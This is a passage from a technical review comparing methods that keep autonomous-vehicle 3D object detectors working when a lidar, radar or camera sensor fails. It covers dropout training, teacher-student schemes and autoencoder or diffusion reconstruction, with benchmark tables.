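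Retraining brought little benefit. Without lidar, the retrained network scored 44.5 at the strict threshold, against 43.3 for the row the paper labels as plain MVDNet. As the previous section argued, 43.3 is probably the score of a separate radar-only detector, so the retrained network probably only roughly matches a single-sensor baseline. A second set of runs, trained only on clear lidar, avoids that problem because its plain MVDNet scores look like real results from blank inputs. In those runs, adding blank inputs to the training raised the score without lidar from 40.1 to 40.8 and lowered the score without radar from 64.8 to 64.5. MVDNet already proposes vehicles from each sensor separately, so it probably had less to gain from this kind of training than a network that fails outright when a sensor is missing.

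Blanking only one sensor during training made the network rely more on the other. Training with only the lidar blanked raised the score without lidar to 47.4 but lowered the score without radar to 62.5. Training with only the radar blanked lowered the score without lidar to 40.1. Li and colleagues concluded that direct training on blank inputs teaches the network to work with each sensor separately and weakens the fusion of the two.

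### ST-MVDNet: a teacher with both sensors, a student with one

ST-MVDNet keeps MVDNet's architecture and changes only the training, which uses two copies of the network, a teacher and a student. The teacher always receives input from both sensors, while the student sometimes has one input blanked and learns to reproduce the teacher's detections anyway.

1. Train the student alone for 10,000 steps on labelled frames with both sensors, with simulated fog on the lidar half of the time.
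2. Copy the student's weights into the teacher.
3. Run the teacher on a frame with both sensors. Keep the boxes that it scores above 0.8 and delete duplicates.
4. Run the student on the same frame with both sensors, then with a blank lidar, then with a blank radar. Adjust its weights to reduce the losses described below.
5. Move the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's, then return to step 3. This stage lasts 80,000 steps.

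The last step uses a moving average,

teacher ← 0.9996 × teacher + 0.0004 × student.

Each version of the student thus has only a tiny weight in the teacher, and that weight halves after about 1,700 further steps. The teacher behaves like an average of many recent students, which makes it steadier than any of them. After training, the researchers discard the student and keep the teacher, so the finished detector is no larger than MVDNet.

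The total loss is the sum of three parts with equal weight:

L = L_detect + L_consist + L_strong.

L_detect compares the student's output from both sensors with the human labels, covering both whether a vehicle is present and where its box lies. L_consist compares the student's output from both sensors with the teacher's boxes. L_strong compares the student's output with one sensor blank to the teacher's boxes, and sums the losses for blank lidar and blank radar. Li and colleagues left box positions out of both teacher-based losses because the teacher's confidence score measures how sure it is that a vehicle is present, not how accurately it has placed the box.

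They then removed parts of the loss to see what each contributes.

| Training | Blank radar, IoU 0.5 | Blank radar, IoU 0.8 | Blank lidar, IoU 0.5 | Blank lidar, IoU 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three losses | 88.7 | 73.2 | 82.6 | 70.6 |
| Without L_consist | 87.9 | 72.8 | 81.0 | 67.8 |
| Without L_strong | 85.7 | 70.4 | 75.1 | 51.6 |
| Without either | 82.7 | 68.7 | 73.4 | 48.8 |
| MVDNet with blank inputs and human labels | 82.5 | 68.4 | 73.6 | 44.5 |

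L_strong matters most, especially when lidar is missing. It adds 19 points at the strict threshold and 7.5 at the loose one. It also avoids the trade-off that plain blank inputs caused. A student trained with only the lidar blanked scored 70.4 without lidar, and its score without radar also held up.

With both sensors present, ST-MVDNet scores 80.7 at the strict threshold and the version without L_strong scores 80.2, so preparing for a missing sensor does not lower the score here. Almost all of ST-MVDNet's large lead over MVDNet, which scores 74.6, comes from the other parts of the training.

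The score without lidar, 70.6, is hard to interpret. It is 27 points above the 43.3 of Qian and colleagues' radar-only detector and only 2 points below their lidar-only detector in clear weather. That would mean radar alone can place boxes almost as precisely as lidar, even though, over most of the scored area, the Oxford radar's angular steps are wider than the sideways error that the strict threshold allows. The loss that produced the gain also has no term for box position, yet the gain is largest where position matters most. This may be because L_strong improves the ranking of the boxes, so that well-placed ones get higher scores.

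ST-MVDNet copes well with a blank lidar on this dataset, but the paper does not include a radar-only detector trained with the same teacher method, which would help to explain why. If that detector also reached about 70, better training of the radar branch would explain the result. If it stayed near 45, learning from a teacher with lidar would have made the network much better at using radar than training on labels alone can.

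### CMT: from nothing to a usable score without lidar

*Cross Modal Transformer* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces CMT, a detector that turns camera images and the lidar map into tokens, which are feature vectors tagged with a 3D position. A set of queries, each standing for one possible object, collects information from all the tokens at once through attention. If a sensor fails, its tokens are absent, and the network doesn't need zeros to fill the gap.

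After ordinary training, CMT scored a mAP of 69.1 on nuScenes with both cameras and lidar but 0.0 with cameras alone, because its queries had learned to rely on the lidar tokens. Yan and colleagues then used what they call masked-modal training, in which the model receives both sensors in half of the steps, cameras alone in a quarter and lidar alone in a quarter.

| Test input | Ordinary training (mAP) | Masked-modal training (mAP) | Single-sensor version (mAP) |
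|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar and cameras | 69.1 | 70.3 | – |
| Lidar only | 48.7 | 61.7 | 62.4 |
| Cameras only | 0.0 | 38.3 | 40.6 |

With this training, the score with both sensors rose by 1.2 points. Without it, CMT loses 20 points when its cameras fail, leaving only lidar, and scores well below a plain lidar detector. The training recovers 13 of those points.

In the paper's tables, NDS falls from 72.9 to 44.7 without lidar and to 68.1 without cameras. The paper's text swaps the two drops, giving 4.8 points for missing lidar and 28.2 for missing cameras. Losing one of the six cameras lowers NDS by 0.7 points on average, or by 1.1 if it is the front camera.

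The same training method also helped BEVFusion, which has a quite different design. BEVFusion had failed completely without lidar in Xie and colleagues' tests, but after Yan and colleagues retrained it this way, it reached an mAP of about 32 from cameras alone. Dropout alone cannot make TransFusion work without lidar, because its proposals come from the lidar.

### MEFormer: every combination in every step

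With one sensor missing, CMT still does worse than a version of itself trained without that sensor. The gap is 0.7 points of mAP without cameras and 2.3 without lidar. Cha, Joo and colleagues (2024) pointed this out in *Robust Multimodal 3D Object Detection via Modality-Agnostic Decoding and Proximity-based Modality Ensemble* and took it as a sign that CMT still relies too much on one sensor. The gaps are small, but a car with two spare single-sensor detectors would do better when a sensor fails than one with CMT alone.

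MEFormer keeps CMT's structure but changes how it trains the decoder, the part in which queries gather information and turn into boxes. Masked-modal training picks one combination of sensors for each step, whereas MEFormer runs the same decoder three times on every frame, once with both sensors, once with lidar alone and once with cameras alone. It matches each set of boxes to the true vehicles separately and adds the three losses with equal weight. Training the single-sensor cases therefore doesn't reduce the number of frames that train both sensors together.

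The detector reaches a mAP of 63.6 with lidar alone and 42.5 with cameras alone, which are 1.2 and 1.9 points higher than the single-sensor versions of CMT. With both sensors, it reaches 71.3, compared with 70.3 for CMT. Each training step needs more computation, but the finished detector runs the decoder only once.

A network that has lost a sensor can outperform one built for the remaining sensor. Cha and colleagues attribute this to the shared decoder, which has to learn to extract both the shape of the scene and the type of object from whatever input it gets. Training on lidar data probably teaches the decoder something about where vehicles can be that also helps when it works from images. Testing for this kind of benefit in ST-MVDNet would require a radar-only baseline.

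The advantage mostly disappears when the lidar is degraded rather than missing. With the lidar cut from 32 beams to 4, the new training raised mAP only from 54.9 to 55.0. Adding a second module, which compares the boxes from all three decoder runs and combines those that lie close together, raised it to 55.9. Cha and colleagues switched that module off in the missing-sensor tests.

### Designs that accept any subset of sensors

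Other researchers have changed the fusion step so that a missing sensor does not disrupt later layers. *UniBEV* fuses its lidar and camera maps with a weighted average. Each map has 256 channels, one for each quantity that the network computes per grid cell. For every channel, the network learns one number per sensor, and a softmax over the available sensors turns these numbers into weights.

In a made-up example, a channel has a learned number of 1 for lidar and 0 for cameras, so the softmax gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the lidar feature is 2 and the camera feature is 1, the fused value is 1.73. When the lidar fails, the softmax runs over the camera alone, so the camera's weight becomes 1 and the fused value is 1. With fixed weights, the fused value would have been 0.27, far below what the later layers normally receive for a vehicle. The same formula works for three or more sensors.

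The weights are fixed after training, so they cannot adjust to fog or a dark street. The lidar weights add up to 149.9 over the 256 channels and the camera weights to 106.1, so the network relies more on lidar than on the camera but does not depend on lidar for every channel.

*UniBEV* was trained with both sensors in half of the frames, lidar alone in a quarter and cameras alone in a quarter. It scores an mAP of 64.2 with both sensors, 58.2 with lidar and 35.0 with cameras, while versions built for a single sensor score 57.8 with lidar and 36.9 with cameras. With the same training, BEVFusion reached only 22.6 from cameras, and MetaBEV, which fuses the lidar and camera maps with attention, reached 25.9. All these scores are lower than usual because every model was trained without data augmentation, the common practice of adding altered copies of the training data. The paper does not include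 a version trained without dropping sensors, so the effect of this training on the score with both sensors is unknown.

*SB-BEVFUSION* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) modifies BEVFusion to average the two sensors' feature maps instead of concatenating them. When only one map is present, it passes on unchanged. The result goes through the same layers in every case, and this single shared branch gives the method its name. The network is trained on each frame with both maps and with each map alone, in shuffled order.

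| Test input | SB-BEVFusion (mAP) | BEVFusion, ordinary training (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar and cameras | 67.4 | 66.9 |
| Lidar only | 64.5 | 56.4 |
| Cameras only | 20.0 | 1.1 |

The lidar-only result is excellent, within 0.2 points of the 64.7 that Xie and colleagues measured for a lidar-only BEVFusion. The camera-only result is poor, 15.6 points below the camera-only version, probably because Essl and colleagues froze the networks that process each sensor and trained only the layers after them, for three epochs, or passes through the expanded training set. The frozen camera network had learned its features alongside a working lidar and had never needed to locate vehicles on its own. Training the later layers cannot add depth information that the camera features do not contain. Essl and colleagues suggest another reason for UniBEV's lead here, its use of attention to build the camera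 map.

They also tried a gentler schedule that gradually reduces one sensor's contribution from full strength to zero during training. On their benchmark of corrupted data, it did worse than both simple averaging and the original BEVFusion.

*MambaFusion* replaces fixed weights with weights that vary from place to place. For every cell of the top-down grid, a small network looks at the density of lidar points, the spread of the camera's depth estimates, signs of occlusion, the agreement between cameras and the distance from the car. From these it computes a gate g between 0 and 1. Each sensor also gets an estimate of its own uncertainty, the variance σ². The camera's share of the fused feature is then

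(g/σ_C²) / (g/σ_C² + (1 − g)/σ_L²).

If g is 0.5 and the lidar's variance in a cell is four times the camera's, the camera's share is 0.8. A cell with no lidar points can in principle rely almost entirely on the camera.

Before the gate, however, *MambaFusion* passes each sensor's features through attention to the other sensor. In the published equations, the camera stream takes its values from the lidar map, so a blank lidar map would leave that stream with no camera features. Attention blocks normally add the original features back at the end, as MVDNet's does, and *MambaFusion* presumably does the same.

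MambaFusion also drops one sensor at random during training, with a probability of 0.15. The ablations in the main paper remove modules and losses one at a time but never the dropout, so they do not show whether the model's robustness comes from the gates or the dropout. Without lidar, it keeps 67.3% of its mAP, which would be about 50 points if the percentage refers to its validation score of 74.9. That is far more than CMT or UniBEV reach without lidar, but MambaFusion also combines camera data over several frames, which helps any camera-based detector.

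### Which losses to include in the training

The *UniBEV* experiments also varied the mix of single-sensor frames while keeping half of the frames complete.

| Single-sensor frames in training | Both sensors (mAP) | Lidar only (mAP) | Cameras only (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All camera-only | 63.2 | 45.5 | 36.0 |
| 75% camera-only, 25% lidar-only | 64.0 | 57.8 | 35.8 |
| Half and half | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |
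| 25% camera-only, 75% lidar-only | 63.8 | 58.3 | 33.2 |
| All lidar-only | 60.8 | 55.9 | 3.0 |

A few frames of each kind are enough. The camera score reaches 33.2 once a quarter of the single-sensor frames are camera-only, and raising that share further adds less than 3 points. Camera-only frames also improve detection from lidar alone. Without them (bottom row), the network does worse on lidar-only input, although it has trained on more of it. The weaker sensor needs the extra frames more, and favouring it slightly barely lowers accuracy.

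Training a network with some images missing does not prepare it to lose all of them. In *RCTrans*, Li, Yang and Lei (2025) fused six cameras with the sparse radars of nuScenes and dropped three of the six images at random during training. With three images missing at test time, AP for cars fell only from 73.4 to 68.8. With all six missing, a condition the network had not been trained on, it fell to 20.3, while CenterPoint, a radar-only detector, scored 30.6 on the same data.

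Without radar, it still scored 62.5. This fits the earlier finding that nuScenes radars carry little information, although the 11-point drop is larger than one might expect. Li, Yang and Lei compare the 62.5 with 49.4 for BEVDepth, a camera-only detector, but BEVDepth is an older and weaker design. A fair comparison would use a camera-only version of their own network, trained and scored in the same way.

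### Radar frames that arrive late

Radar often lags behind lidar, and a late frame, unlike a missing one, contains real echoes in the wrong places. In Qian and colleagues' experiment with uncorrected timing, the detector scored 11 points lower than their lidar-only version at the strict threshold. At an IoU of 0.5 it scored about 3 points higher, because the looser threshold tolerates most of the position error.

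If a radar frame's time stamp shows that it is too old, the car's software can discard the frame and let a detector with dropout training continue on lidar alone. ST-MVDNet scores 73.2 at the strict threshold in that case. Discarding the frame may not help a network without such training, because it also loses several points when the radar input is blank.

The other approach is to train on old radar data with their age as an input. RCTrans adds the points of six earlier radar sweeps to the current one and gives the network each point's measured speed and age. The network can then learn to correct a point's position for the time that has passed. For example, a 0.1-second-old echo from a car receding at 10 m/s belongs 1 m farther away. This works only for motion towards or away from the radar. The sensor does not measure sideways speed, so the points from a car crossing the road ahead stay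 in their old place. The correction would not work with the Oxford radar, which records no speed. Li, Yang and Lei did not test how far the radar can lag before accuracy drops.

Dropout training on its own does little to help a detector handle late data. Essl and colleagues tested their detector with lidar and camera data out of step. At the highest severity, it scored 47.1 NDS, against 46.8 for the original BEVFusion. Both scored about 70 on clean data.

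### Comparing the methods

The table shows how much performance each method keeps after losing a sensor, how that compares with a single-sensor baseline, and how preparing for the loss affects the score when both sensors are present. The MVDNet and ST-MVDNet rows give AP at an IoU of 0.8 in clear weather, the row for Mohta and colleagues gives vehicle AP at an IoU of 0.7, and the others give mAP on nuScenes.

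| Detector | Lost sensor | Both sensors | After the loss | Share kept | Against single-sensor baseline | Effect on score with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVDNet, blank inputs | Radar | 71.7 | 68.4 | 95% | −4.1 | −2.9 |
| MVDNet, blank inputs | Lidar | 71.7 | 44.5 | 62% | +1.2 | −2.9 |
| ST-MVDNet | Radar | 80.7 | 73.2 | 91% | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| ST-MVDNet | Lidar | 80.7 | 70.6 | 87% | +27.3 | +0.5 |
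| Mohta and colleagues | Radar | 85.9 | 85.3 | 99% | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| CMT | Cameras | 70.3 | 61.7 | 88% | −0.7 | +1.2 |
| CMT | Lidar | 70.3 | 38.3 | 54% | −2.3 | +1.2 |
| MEFormer | Cameras | 71.3 | 63.6 | 89% | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| MEFormer | Lidar | 71.3 | 42.5 | 60% | +1.9 | +1.0 |
| UniBEV | Cameras | 64.2 | 58.2 | 91% | +0.4 | Unknown |
| UniBEV | Lidar | 64.2 | 35.0 | 55% | −1.9 | Unknown |
| SB-BEVFusion | Cameras | 67.4 | 64.5 | 96% | −0.2 | +0.5 |
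| SB-BEVFusion | Lidar | 67.4 | 20.0 | 30% | −15.6 | +0.5 |

The baselines are not equally good. MVDNet and ST-MVDNet are compared with Qian and colleagues' single-sensor detectors, which were trained without the later improvements. The baselines for SB-BEVFusion come from Xie and colleagues, and its result in the last column also includes the effect of switching from concatenation to averaging. MEFormer is compared with single-sensor versions of CMT, but MEFormer's effect on the score with both sensors is measured against a CMT that already had masked-modal training.

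The share of its score that a detector keeps without a sensor is the least useful of these measures. MVDNet with blank inputs keeps 95% of its score without radar, a larger share than ST-MVDNet keeps, but its score is 9 points lower than ST-MVDNet's when both have all their sensors and 5 points lower when both lack radar. The share also depends on how much the lost sensor contributed, which is why the detector from Mohta and colleagues can keep 99%.

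There is little evidence that preparing a detector for a missing sensor reduces its accuracy when all sensors work. Only plain blank-input training of MVDNet shows a clear loss, and the shorter frame history may explain part of it. However, Mohta and colleagues found that accuracy fell at high dropout rates, so avoiding a loss depends on keeping most training frames complete, or on running every sensor combination on every frame, as MEFormer does.

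The methods are best distinguished by how far they score from a camera-only detector when the lidar is missing. CMT and UniBEV come within about 2 points of it, and MEFormer beats it. SB-BEVFusion falls far short, probably because its camera network stayed frozen. This suggests that dropout training has to update the layers that process each sensor, not only the layers that combine them. CramNet's finding that the zeros belong late in the network is consistent with this, because its early layers kept training throughout.

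Even MEFormer loses 29 points of mAP when the lidar fails. Nearly all of that loss comes from the difference between lidar and cameras as sensors, since a detector built for cameras does no better than MEFormer does without lidar. The evidence for lidar and radar is much thinner, coming from one research group, one radar and one dataset, with boxes scored only out to 32 m. The most impressive result in the table, ST-MVDNet's 70.6 without lidar, still lacks a proper radar-only baseline for comparison.

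## Reconstruction experiments: autoencoders that fill in the missing sensor

Dropout training trains a detector to work with less input. Another approach uses an extra network to estimate the data or features that the failed sensor would have supplied, so the detector can run much as it does when all sensors work. This network is usually an autoencoder, which compresses its input into a short code and rebuilds the input from that code.

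Autoencoders can rebuild much of the missing sensor data when trained on incomplete inputs. There is weaker evidence that this helps a car detect other vehicles. Several studies measured only how closely the rebuilt data resembled the original, and nearly all the detection tests used cameras and lidar.

### From one sensor to two

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder e turns the input x into a latent code z = e(x), and the decoder d turns the code back into an estimate of the input. Training lowers the reconstruction loss

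‖x − d(e(x))‖²,

which is the sum of the squared differences between the input and the rebuilt version. The code holds far fewer numbers than the input, so the network cannot simply copy the data through. It has to learn regularities, for example that a car has a typical length and width.

Lidar data suit this method better than radar data. *Deep, spatially coherent Occupancy Maps based on Radar Measurements* (2019) compares autoencoders that turn lidar or radar input into a map of free and occupied space. The lidar version recovered the outlines of objects well, while the radar version smeared them. *RadarGen* (2025), which generates radar points from camera images, also tests passing real radar points through a ready-made autoencoder. In one example, converting the points to an image and back shifted them by 0.21 m on average, and adding the autoencoder raised the error to 2.97 m, more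 than the width of a car. An autoencoder designed for sparse radar data would probably do better.

For lidar and radar together, a fused autoencoder computes one code from both inputs, z = e(x_L, x_R), and has a separate decoder for each sensor. If the same code also feeds a vehicle detector, the joint loss has three parts:

L = λ_L ‖x_L − d_L(z)‖² + λ_R ‖x_R − d_R(z)‖² + λ_D L_detect.

The first two terms measure how well the network rebuilds each sensor's data, and L_detect compares the predicted boxes with the labelled ones. The researchers choose the weights λ, which affect what the network learns. MVDNet's grids, for example, hold 36 lidar numbers for every radar number, so with equal weights the network would mostly learn to rebuild lidar. The reconstruction terms need no labels, so the network can also train on unlabelled recordings.

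### Why compression alone gives no protection

A fused autoencoder trained only on complete frames can fail as badly as any other fusion network when a sensor is missing. Suppose a grid cell has one lidar feature l and one radar feature r, and both equal 1 where there is a vehicle and 0 elsewhere. The network can use the average z = (l + r)/2 as its code and reconstruct both features as z. If the lidar input is blank (l = 0), a cell with a vehicle gives z = 0.5, and both decoders output 0.5. The network can also use z = l, which ignores the radar. With blank lidar, both decoders then output 0, as if the road were empty. Both solutions have zero error on complete frames, so training only on those frames does not penalize either.

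Suppose that a third of the training frames are complete, a third have a blank lidar and a third have a blank radar, and that the network must always rebuild the complete data. To give 1 for a vehicle in all three cases, an encoder that only adds weighted inputs, z = a·l + b·r, would need a + b = 1, a = 1 and b = 1, which is impossible. The best compromise is a = b = 2/3, which gives 4/3 with both sensors and 2/3 with one. A single nonlinear unit solves the problem, because z = r + max(0, l − r) is the larger of the two features and equals 1 in all three cases. Training on incomplete frames pushes the network towards a solution of this kind.

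The example works because both sensors detect the same thing. Where only the missing sensor measured something, the decoder has to guess, and training with squared error pushes it toward the average of the plausible values. If the radar cannot tell a 1.5 m high car from a 3.5 m high van and both are equally common, the loss is lowest when the decoder outputs 2.5 m, which fits neither vehicle. This averaging may explain part of the smearing in the radar maps. Theory shows that no decoder can add information that the remaining sensor lacks.

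### Masked autoencoders

A denoising autoencoder receives damaged data and is trained to output the original. A masked autoencoder is a version that hides patches of the data. The joint loss is unchanged, but the encoder receives m_L·x_L and m_R·x_R in place of x_L and x_R, where each mask m is 0 for hidden data and 1 for visible data. Setting m_L to 0 everywhere simulates a missing lidar, and the first term of the loss then trains the network to estimate the lidar data from radar alone.

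*MaskFuser* (Duan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to camera and lidar. Its network cuts the feature maps of both sensors into patches and hides 75% of them at random. It then encodes the visible patches, fills the gaps with placeholders and rebuilds the camera image and the lidar grid. The training loss has a squared-error term for each reconstruction, plus terms for depth, road layout and the boxes of nearby vehicles.

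Random masking teaches a network to fill in holes more than to do without a sensor, because it almost always leaves some lidar data near each gap. If each sensor had 64 patches and masking hid three quarters of all patches at random, the chance of hiding every lidar patch would be less than one in ten million.

The MaskFuser experiments measured driving rather than detection, in the CARLA driving simulator. With undamaged inputs, MaskFuser reached a driving score of 49, which combines the distance covered with penalties for mistakes. With 25%, 50% and 75% of the sensor data hidden, it beat the best earlier method by 6.6, 1.5 and 1.6 points. Duan and colleagues also give these gains as percentages, which imply that MaskFuser itself scored about 30, 13 and 7, so the car still drove very badly with three quarters of its input hidden.

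Many masked autoencoders reconstruct data only during training. *Semantics-Guided Multimodal Masked Autoencoder Pretraining for 3D BEV Object Detection* (2026) trains a camera and lidar network to rebuild hidden data, then discards the decoders and moves the encoders and fusion layers into BEVFusion. This kind of training aims to improve features, and its effect when a sensor is missing needs a separate test.

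### The variational version

The autoencoders so far produce a single code, with no indication of how reliable it is. A variational autoencoder produces a Gaussian estimate for each number in the code, with a mean μ and a variance σ². An extra loss term keeps these estimates close to a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. *Deep Generative Modeling of LiDAR Data* (2018) applied a variational autoencoder to lidar scans with noise and missing points.

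With several sensors, each one gets its own encoder, and the network multiplies their Gaussians together with the prior. The product is again a Gaussian. Its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, is the sum of the separate precisions:

1/σ² = 1 + 1/σ_L² + 1/σ_R²

μ = σ² (μ_L/σ_L² + μ_R/σ_R²).

The 1 in the first line is the precision of the prior. When a sensor is missing, the network only leaves out that sensor's term. Suppose lidar estimates one number in the code as 2 with variance 0.25 (precision 4), and radar estimates it as 1 with variance 1 (precision 1).

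| Available sensors | Precision | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar and radar | 6 | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| Lidar only | 5 | 1.6 | 0.20 |
| Radar only | 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Losing the radar hardly changes the estimate, but losing the lidar triples the variance and pulls the mean towards 0, the prior mean. A later layer can in principle use the variance to lower its confidence in a box.

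Leaving out the lidar term has a different effect from feeding the lidar encoder a blank grid. Given a blank grid, the encoder would probably estimate with high precision that the road is empty, and that estimate would outweigh the radar's. The car's software therefore has to detect that the lidar has failed so that it can leave the term out.

The formula also needs training on incomplete inputs. Suppose the network trains only on complete inputs, and the encoders keep their precisions of 4 and 1 but change their means to 1 for lidar and 5 for radar. The combined mean is still (4 × 1 + 1 × 5)/6 = 1.5, so the loss is the same. But radar alone now gives 2.5 and lidar alone gives 0.8, so neither encoder has learned to produce a usable code by itself. *Unified Cross-Modal Medical Image Synthesis with Hierarchical Mixture of Product-of-Experts* (2024), a study of medical scans, confirms that the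 product rule tends to produce mismatched codes unless the training samples incomplete inputs.

The original version of this network, in *Multimodal Generative Models for Scalable Weakly-Supervised Learning* (2018), was trained on both complete and single-sensor examples for this reason. According to *A survey of multimodal deep generative models* (2022), this also lets the network learn from recordings made without one of the sensors.

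Other designs average the sensors' Gaussians instead of multiplying them. *Disentangling shared and private latent factors in multimodal Variational Autoencoders* (2024) describes this mixture rule and a rule that combines it with the product. Averaging forces each encoder to produce a usable code on its own, but combining sensors no longer makes the estimate more precise. In the example above, the mixture has the same mean as the product, 1.5, but a variance of 0.88 instead of 0.17.

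*Multimodal dynamics modeling for off-road autonomous vehicles* (2020) applied the product rule to a real vehicle's sensors, but its network predicts the vehicle's own motion and does not detect other vehicles.

### Fusion by searching for the code

Piechocki, Wang and Bocus (2022), in *Multimodal sensor fusion in the latent representation space*, use a variational autoencoder in another way. They first train it on complete, unlabelled data from all sensors. To fuse new data, they freeze the decoders and search for the code that best explains whatever measurements have arrived. The search lowers

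λ₀‖z‖² + Σ λ_m ‖y_m − χ_m(d_m(z))‖²,

where y_m is what sensor m delivered, d_m is its decoder and χ_m describes which part of the full signal the sensor reported. The first term keeps the code close to the prior. If a sensor delivers nothing, its term drops out of the sum and the others determine the code.

The main test used WiFi signals, which change when a person moves in a room. Two receivers recorded six activities, such as sitting down and walking, in 2,906 four-second samples. With only ten labelled examples per activity, the method reached an F1 score of 0.74, where 1 is perfect, and the best conventional fusion network reached 0.64. With one example per activity, the scores were 0.65 and 0.51.

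The reconstructions were also good with only 196 of 50,176 measurements per receiver. The average error was 0.0035 for one receiver and 0.0061 for the other, not far above the 0.0028 and 0.0049 obtained with eight times as many measurements.

There are good reasons to doubt that the method would work in a car. The two receivers were the same kind of device in the same room, so they probably had far more in common than a lidar and a radar do. The reconstruction tests thinned out both signals but did not remove either one. The search took 10,000 steps per reconstruction, too many for a detector that has to process several frames a second. Piechocki and colleagues also found that the search can get stuck on a wrong code, a risk they reduced by starting from several points.

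### When better reconstruction does not mean better detection

In *MaskedFusion360*, Wagner, Klemp and Fernandez Lopez (2023) trained a network to rebuild lidar data with the help of camera images. They turned each lidar scan into a panoramic image of distance, brightness and height, cut it into patches of 8 by 8 pixels and hid half of them. The network used attention to add information from the camera features to the lidar features, and a decoder then rebuilt the scan. They trained the network on about 70,000 pairs of scans and images from KITTI-360, a German driving dataset.

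On the test data, the similarity between the rebuilt and the real scan was 0.96 with camera features and 0.64 when zeros replaced them, on a scale where 1 means identical. This shows that images contain useful information about what a lidar would measure. But half of the lidar patches were always visible, so the experiment tests a lidar with gaps rather than a missing one. The score without the camera fell during training, from 0.72 after two passes through the data to 0.68 after 57, because the network had learned to depend on the camera.

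Wagner and colleagues did not test detection, and a similarity score is a poor substitute for it. In MVDNet's grid, an average vehicle covers about 338 of 102,400 cells, so ten vehicles cover about 3%. A decoder could erase all ten, rebuild everything else perfectly and still get about 97% of the cells right.

The same caution applies to networks that turn radar data into something like lidar data. *A Deep Automotive Radar Detector using the RaDelft Dataset* (2024) trains a radar network to output a 3D grid of occupied space, using lidar as the correct answer. The researchers first had to remove the lidar points on the road surface and crop the lidar scan to the radar's field of view. They also had to treat speed separately, because the lidar did not measure it.

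*R2LDM* (2025) trains an autoencoder on lidar points, then trains a network to turn radar features into the matching lidar code. The resulting point clouds have up to ten times as many points as the radar delivered. The network adds these points based on what it has learned about typical scenes, so they don't necessarily lead to more correct detections.

### Tests that measured detection

*Sensor Fusion with Failure Robustness*, a master's thesis by Berntsson and Tonderski (2019), is an early and direct test. Its network learns from lidar to estimate the distance of every camera pixel, then turns the pixels into an artificial point cloud. It merges this cloud with the real lidar points before looking for cars, so the artificial cloud remains if the lidar fails. Berntsson and Tonderski simulated the failure of either sensor during training. On KITTI, an older German driving dataset, this one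 network did better than three specialised versions trained on camera alone, lidar alone, and both. The thesis does not separate the effect of the rebuilt point cloud from that of the simulated failures, which are also a form of dropout training.

The 2024 RoboDrive Challenge, a competition on robust perception, included a track whose test data had missing camera frames, missing cameras and a missing roof lidar. The method in *ASF* (Chen, Yang and Wang, 2024) came first on the leaderboard. It adds two parts to the CMT detector. One fills in a lost camera. During pretraining, the network hides part of the image features and rebuilds that part from the features around it, using a squared-error loss. The other supports a weak lidar by collecting image features at ten pixels around each place where a vehicle might be. To simulate a weak lidar in training, the team cut its 32 beams to 16.

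| Detector | All sensors (mAP) | Competition data with lost sensors (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 21.6 |
| FocalFormer3D | 70.5 | 27.1 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 36.4 |
| ASF | 67.8 | 39.5 |

ASF gained 18 points over the official baseline, BEVFusion, but only 3 over CMT, the detector it extends, so most of its lead over the baseline came from CMT. When all sensors worked, ASF scored 2.5 points below CMT, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the thinner lidar. As a rough guide, if mAP averaged over frames, sensors would have to fail in more than about 45% of frames for ASF to outscore CMT overall. The published scores cover all failures together, so they do not show whether the rebuilt camera features or the support for the lidar produced the gain.

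#### DifFUSER

*Diffusion Model for Robust Multi-Sensor Fusion in 3D Object Detection* (Le, Shi and colleagues, 2024) presents DifFUSER, a detector that replaces the autoencoder with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise step by step.

1. Join the camera and lidar features, and keep a complete copy as the target.
2. Add random noise to another copy.
3. Drop some of the camera or lidar features from a third copy, which serves as a guide.
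4. Predict the complete features from the noisy copy and the guide, and detect objects from the prediction.

The loss is the squared error between predicted and complete features, plus the usual detection loss and a loss for mapping the road. Apart from the added noise, this is the joint loss of a masked autoencoder, applied to features instead of raw data. The chance of dropping features rises steadily from 0 to 25% over training. Le and colleagues define this as the chance of dropping each feature, which may not be equivalent to losing a whole sensor. After training, the network starts from pure noise and denoises it in eight steps, guided by the available sensor features.

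With both sensors working, DifFUSER's diffusion part raised mAP from 69.4 to 70.0. The test with a missing sensor measured road mapping, which labels the ground as drivable area, pavement, crossing and so on. With enough diffusion steps, DifFUSER did better on this test than single-sensor detectors.

That result is probably not much evidence of how well vehicles can be detected without lidar, because mapping depends less on lidar than object detection does. In mapping, camera-only BEVFusion scores 56.6 against 62.7 for the full version, or 90%. In object detection, it scores 35.6 against 68.5, or 52%. The eight steps also add delay. With one step, processing takes 123 milliseconds per frame, 24 of them for fusion. If each further step adds another 24 milliseconds, eight steps take about 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 10 m/s travels 3 m.

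#### ModalPatch and prediction from past frames

A sensor that fails for a moment leaves behind the frames it recorded just before. Li, Ma and Li (2026), in *ModalPatch*, use these to estimate the missing features. ModalPatch is a module that they attach to a finished camera and lidar detector, whose weights stay frozen. It stores the feature maps of the last six frames for each sensor. From these it predicts how the features have changed since the last frame, and adds the change to that frame:

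estimated features now = features in the last frame + predicted change.

Training minimizes the squared error between the estimate and the real features. If the sensor input stays missing, the estimate goes into the memory in place of real data, and errors can build up from frame to frame.

A second network estimates the variance σ² of the error at each place in the map. Its loss for an error of size ε is, apart from a constant, ½(ε²/σ² + log σ²). This is lowest when σ² = ε², so the network learns to predict the size of the error. When the two sensors' features then exchange information, places with high estimated variance get less weight.

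Li, Ma and Li tested four detectors on nuScenes and removed each sensor from each frame at random, independently of the other. At a 30% removal rate, both sensors are present in 49% of frames, one in 42% and neither in 9%.

| Detector | No loss (mAP) | 30% loss | 30% with ModalPatch | 50% loss | 50% with ModalPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 48.9 | 56.6 | 35.5 | 46.3 |
| BEVFusion | 68.7 | 43.3 | 50.6 | 27.7 | 31.4 |
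| CMT | 70.1 | 42.9 | 58.8 | 27.2 | 44.2 |
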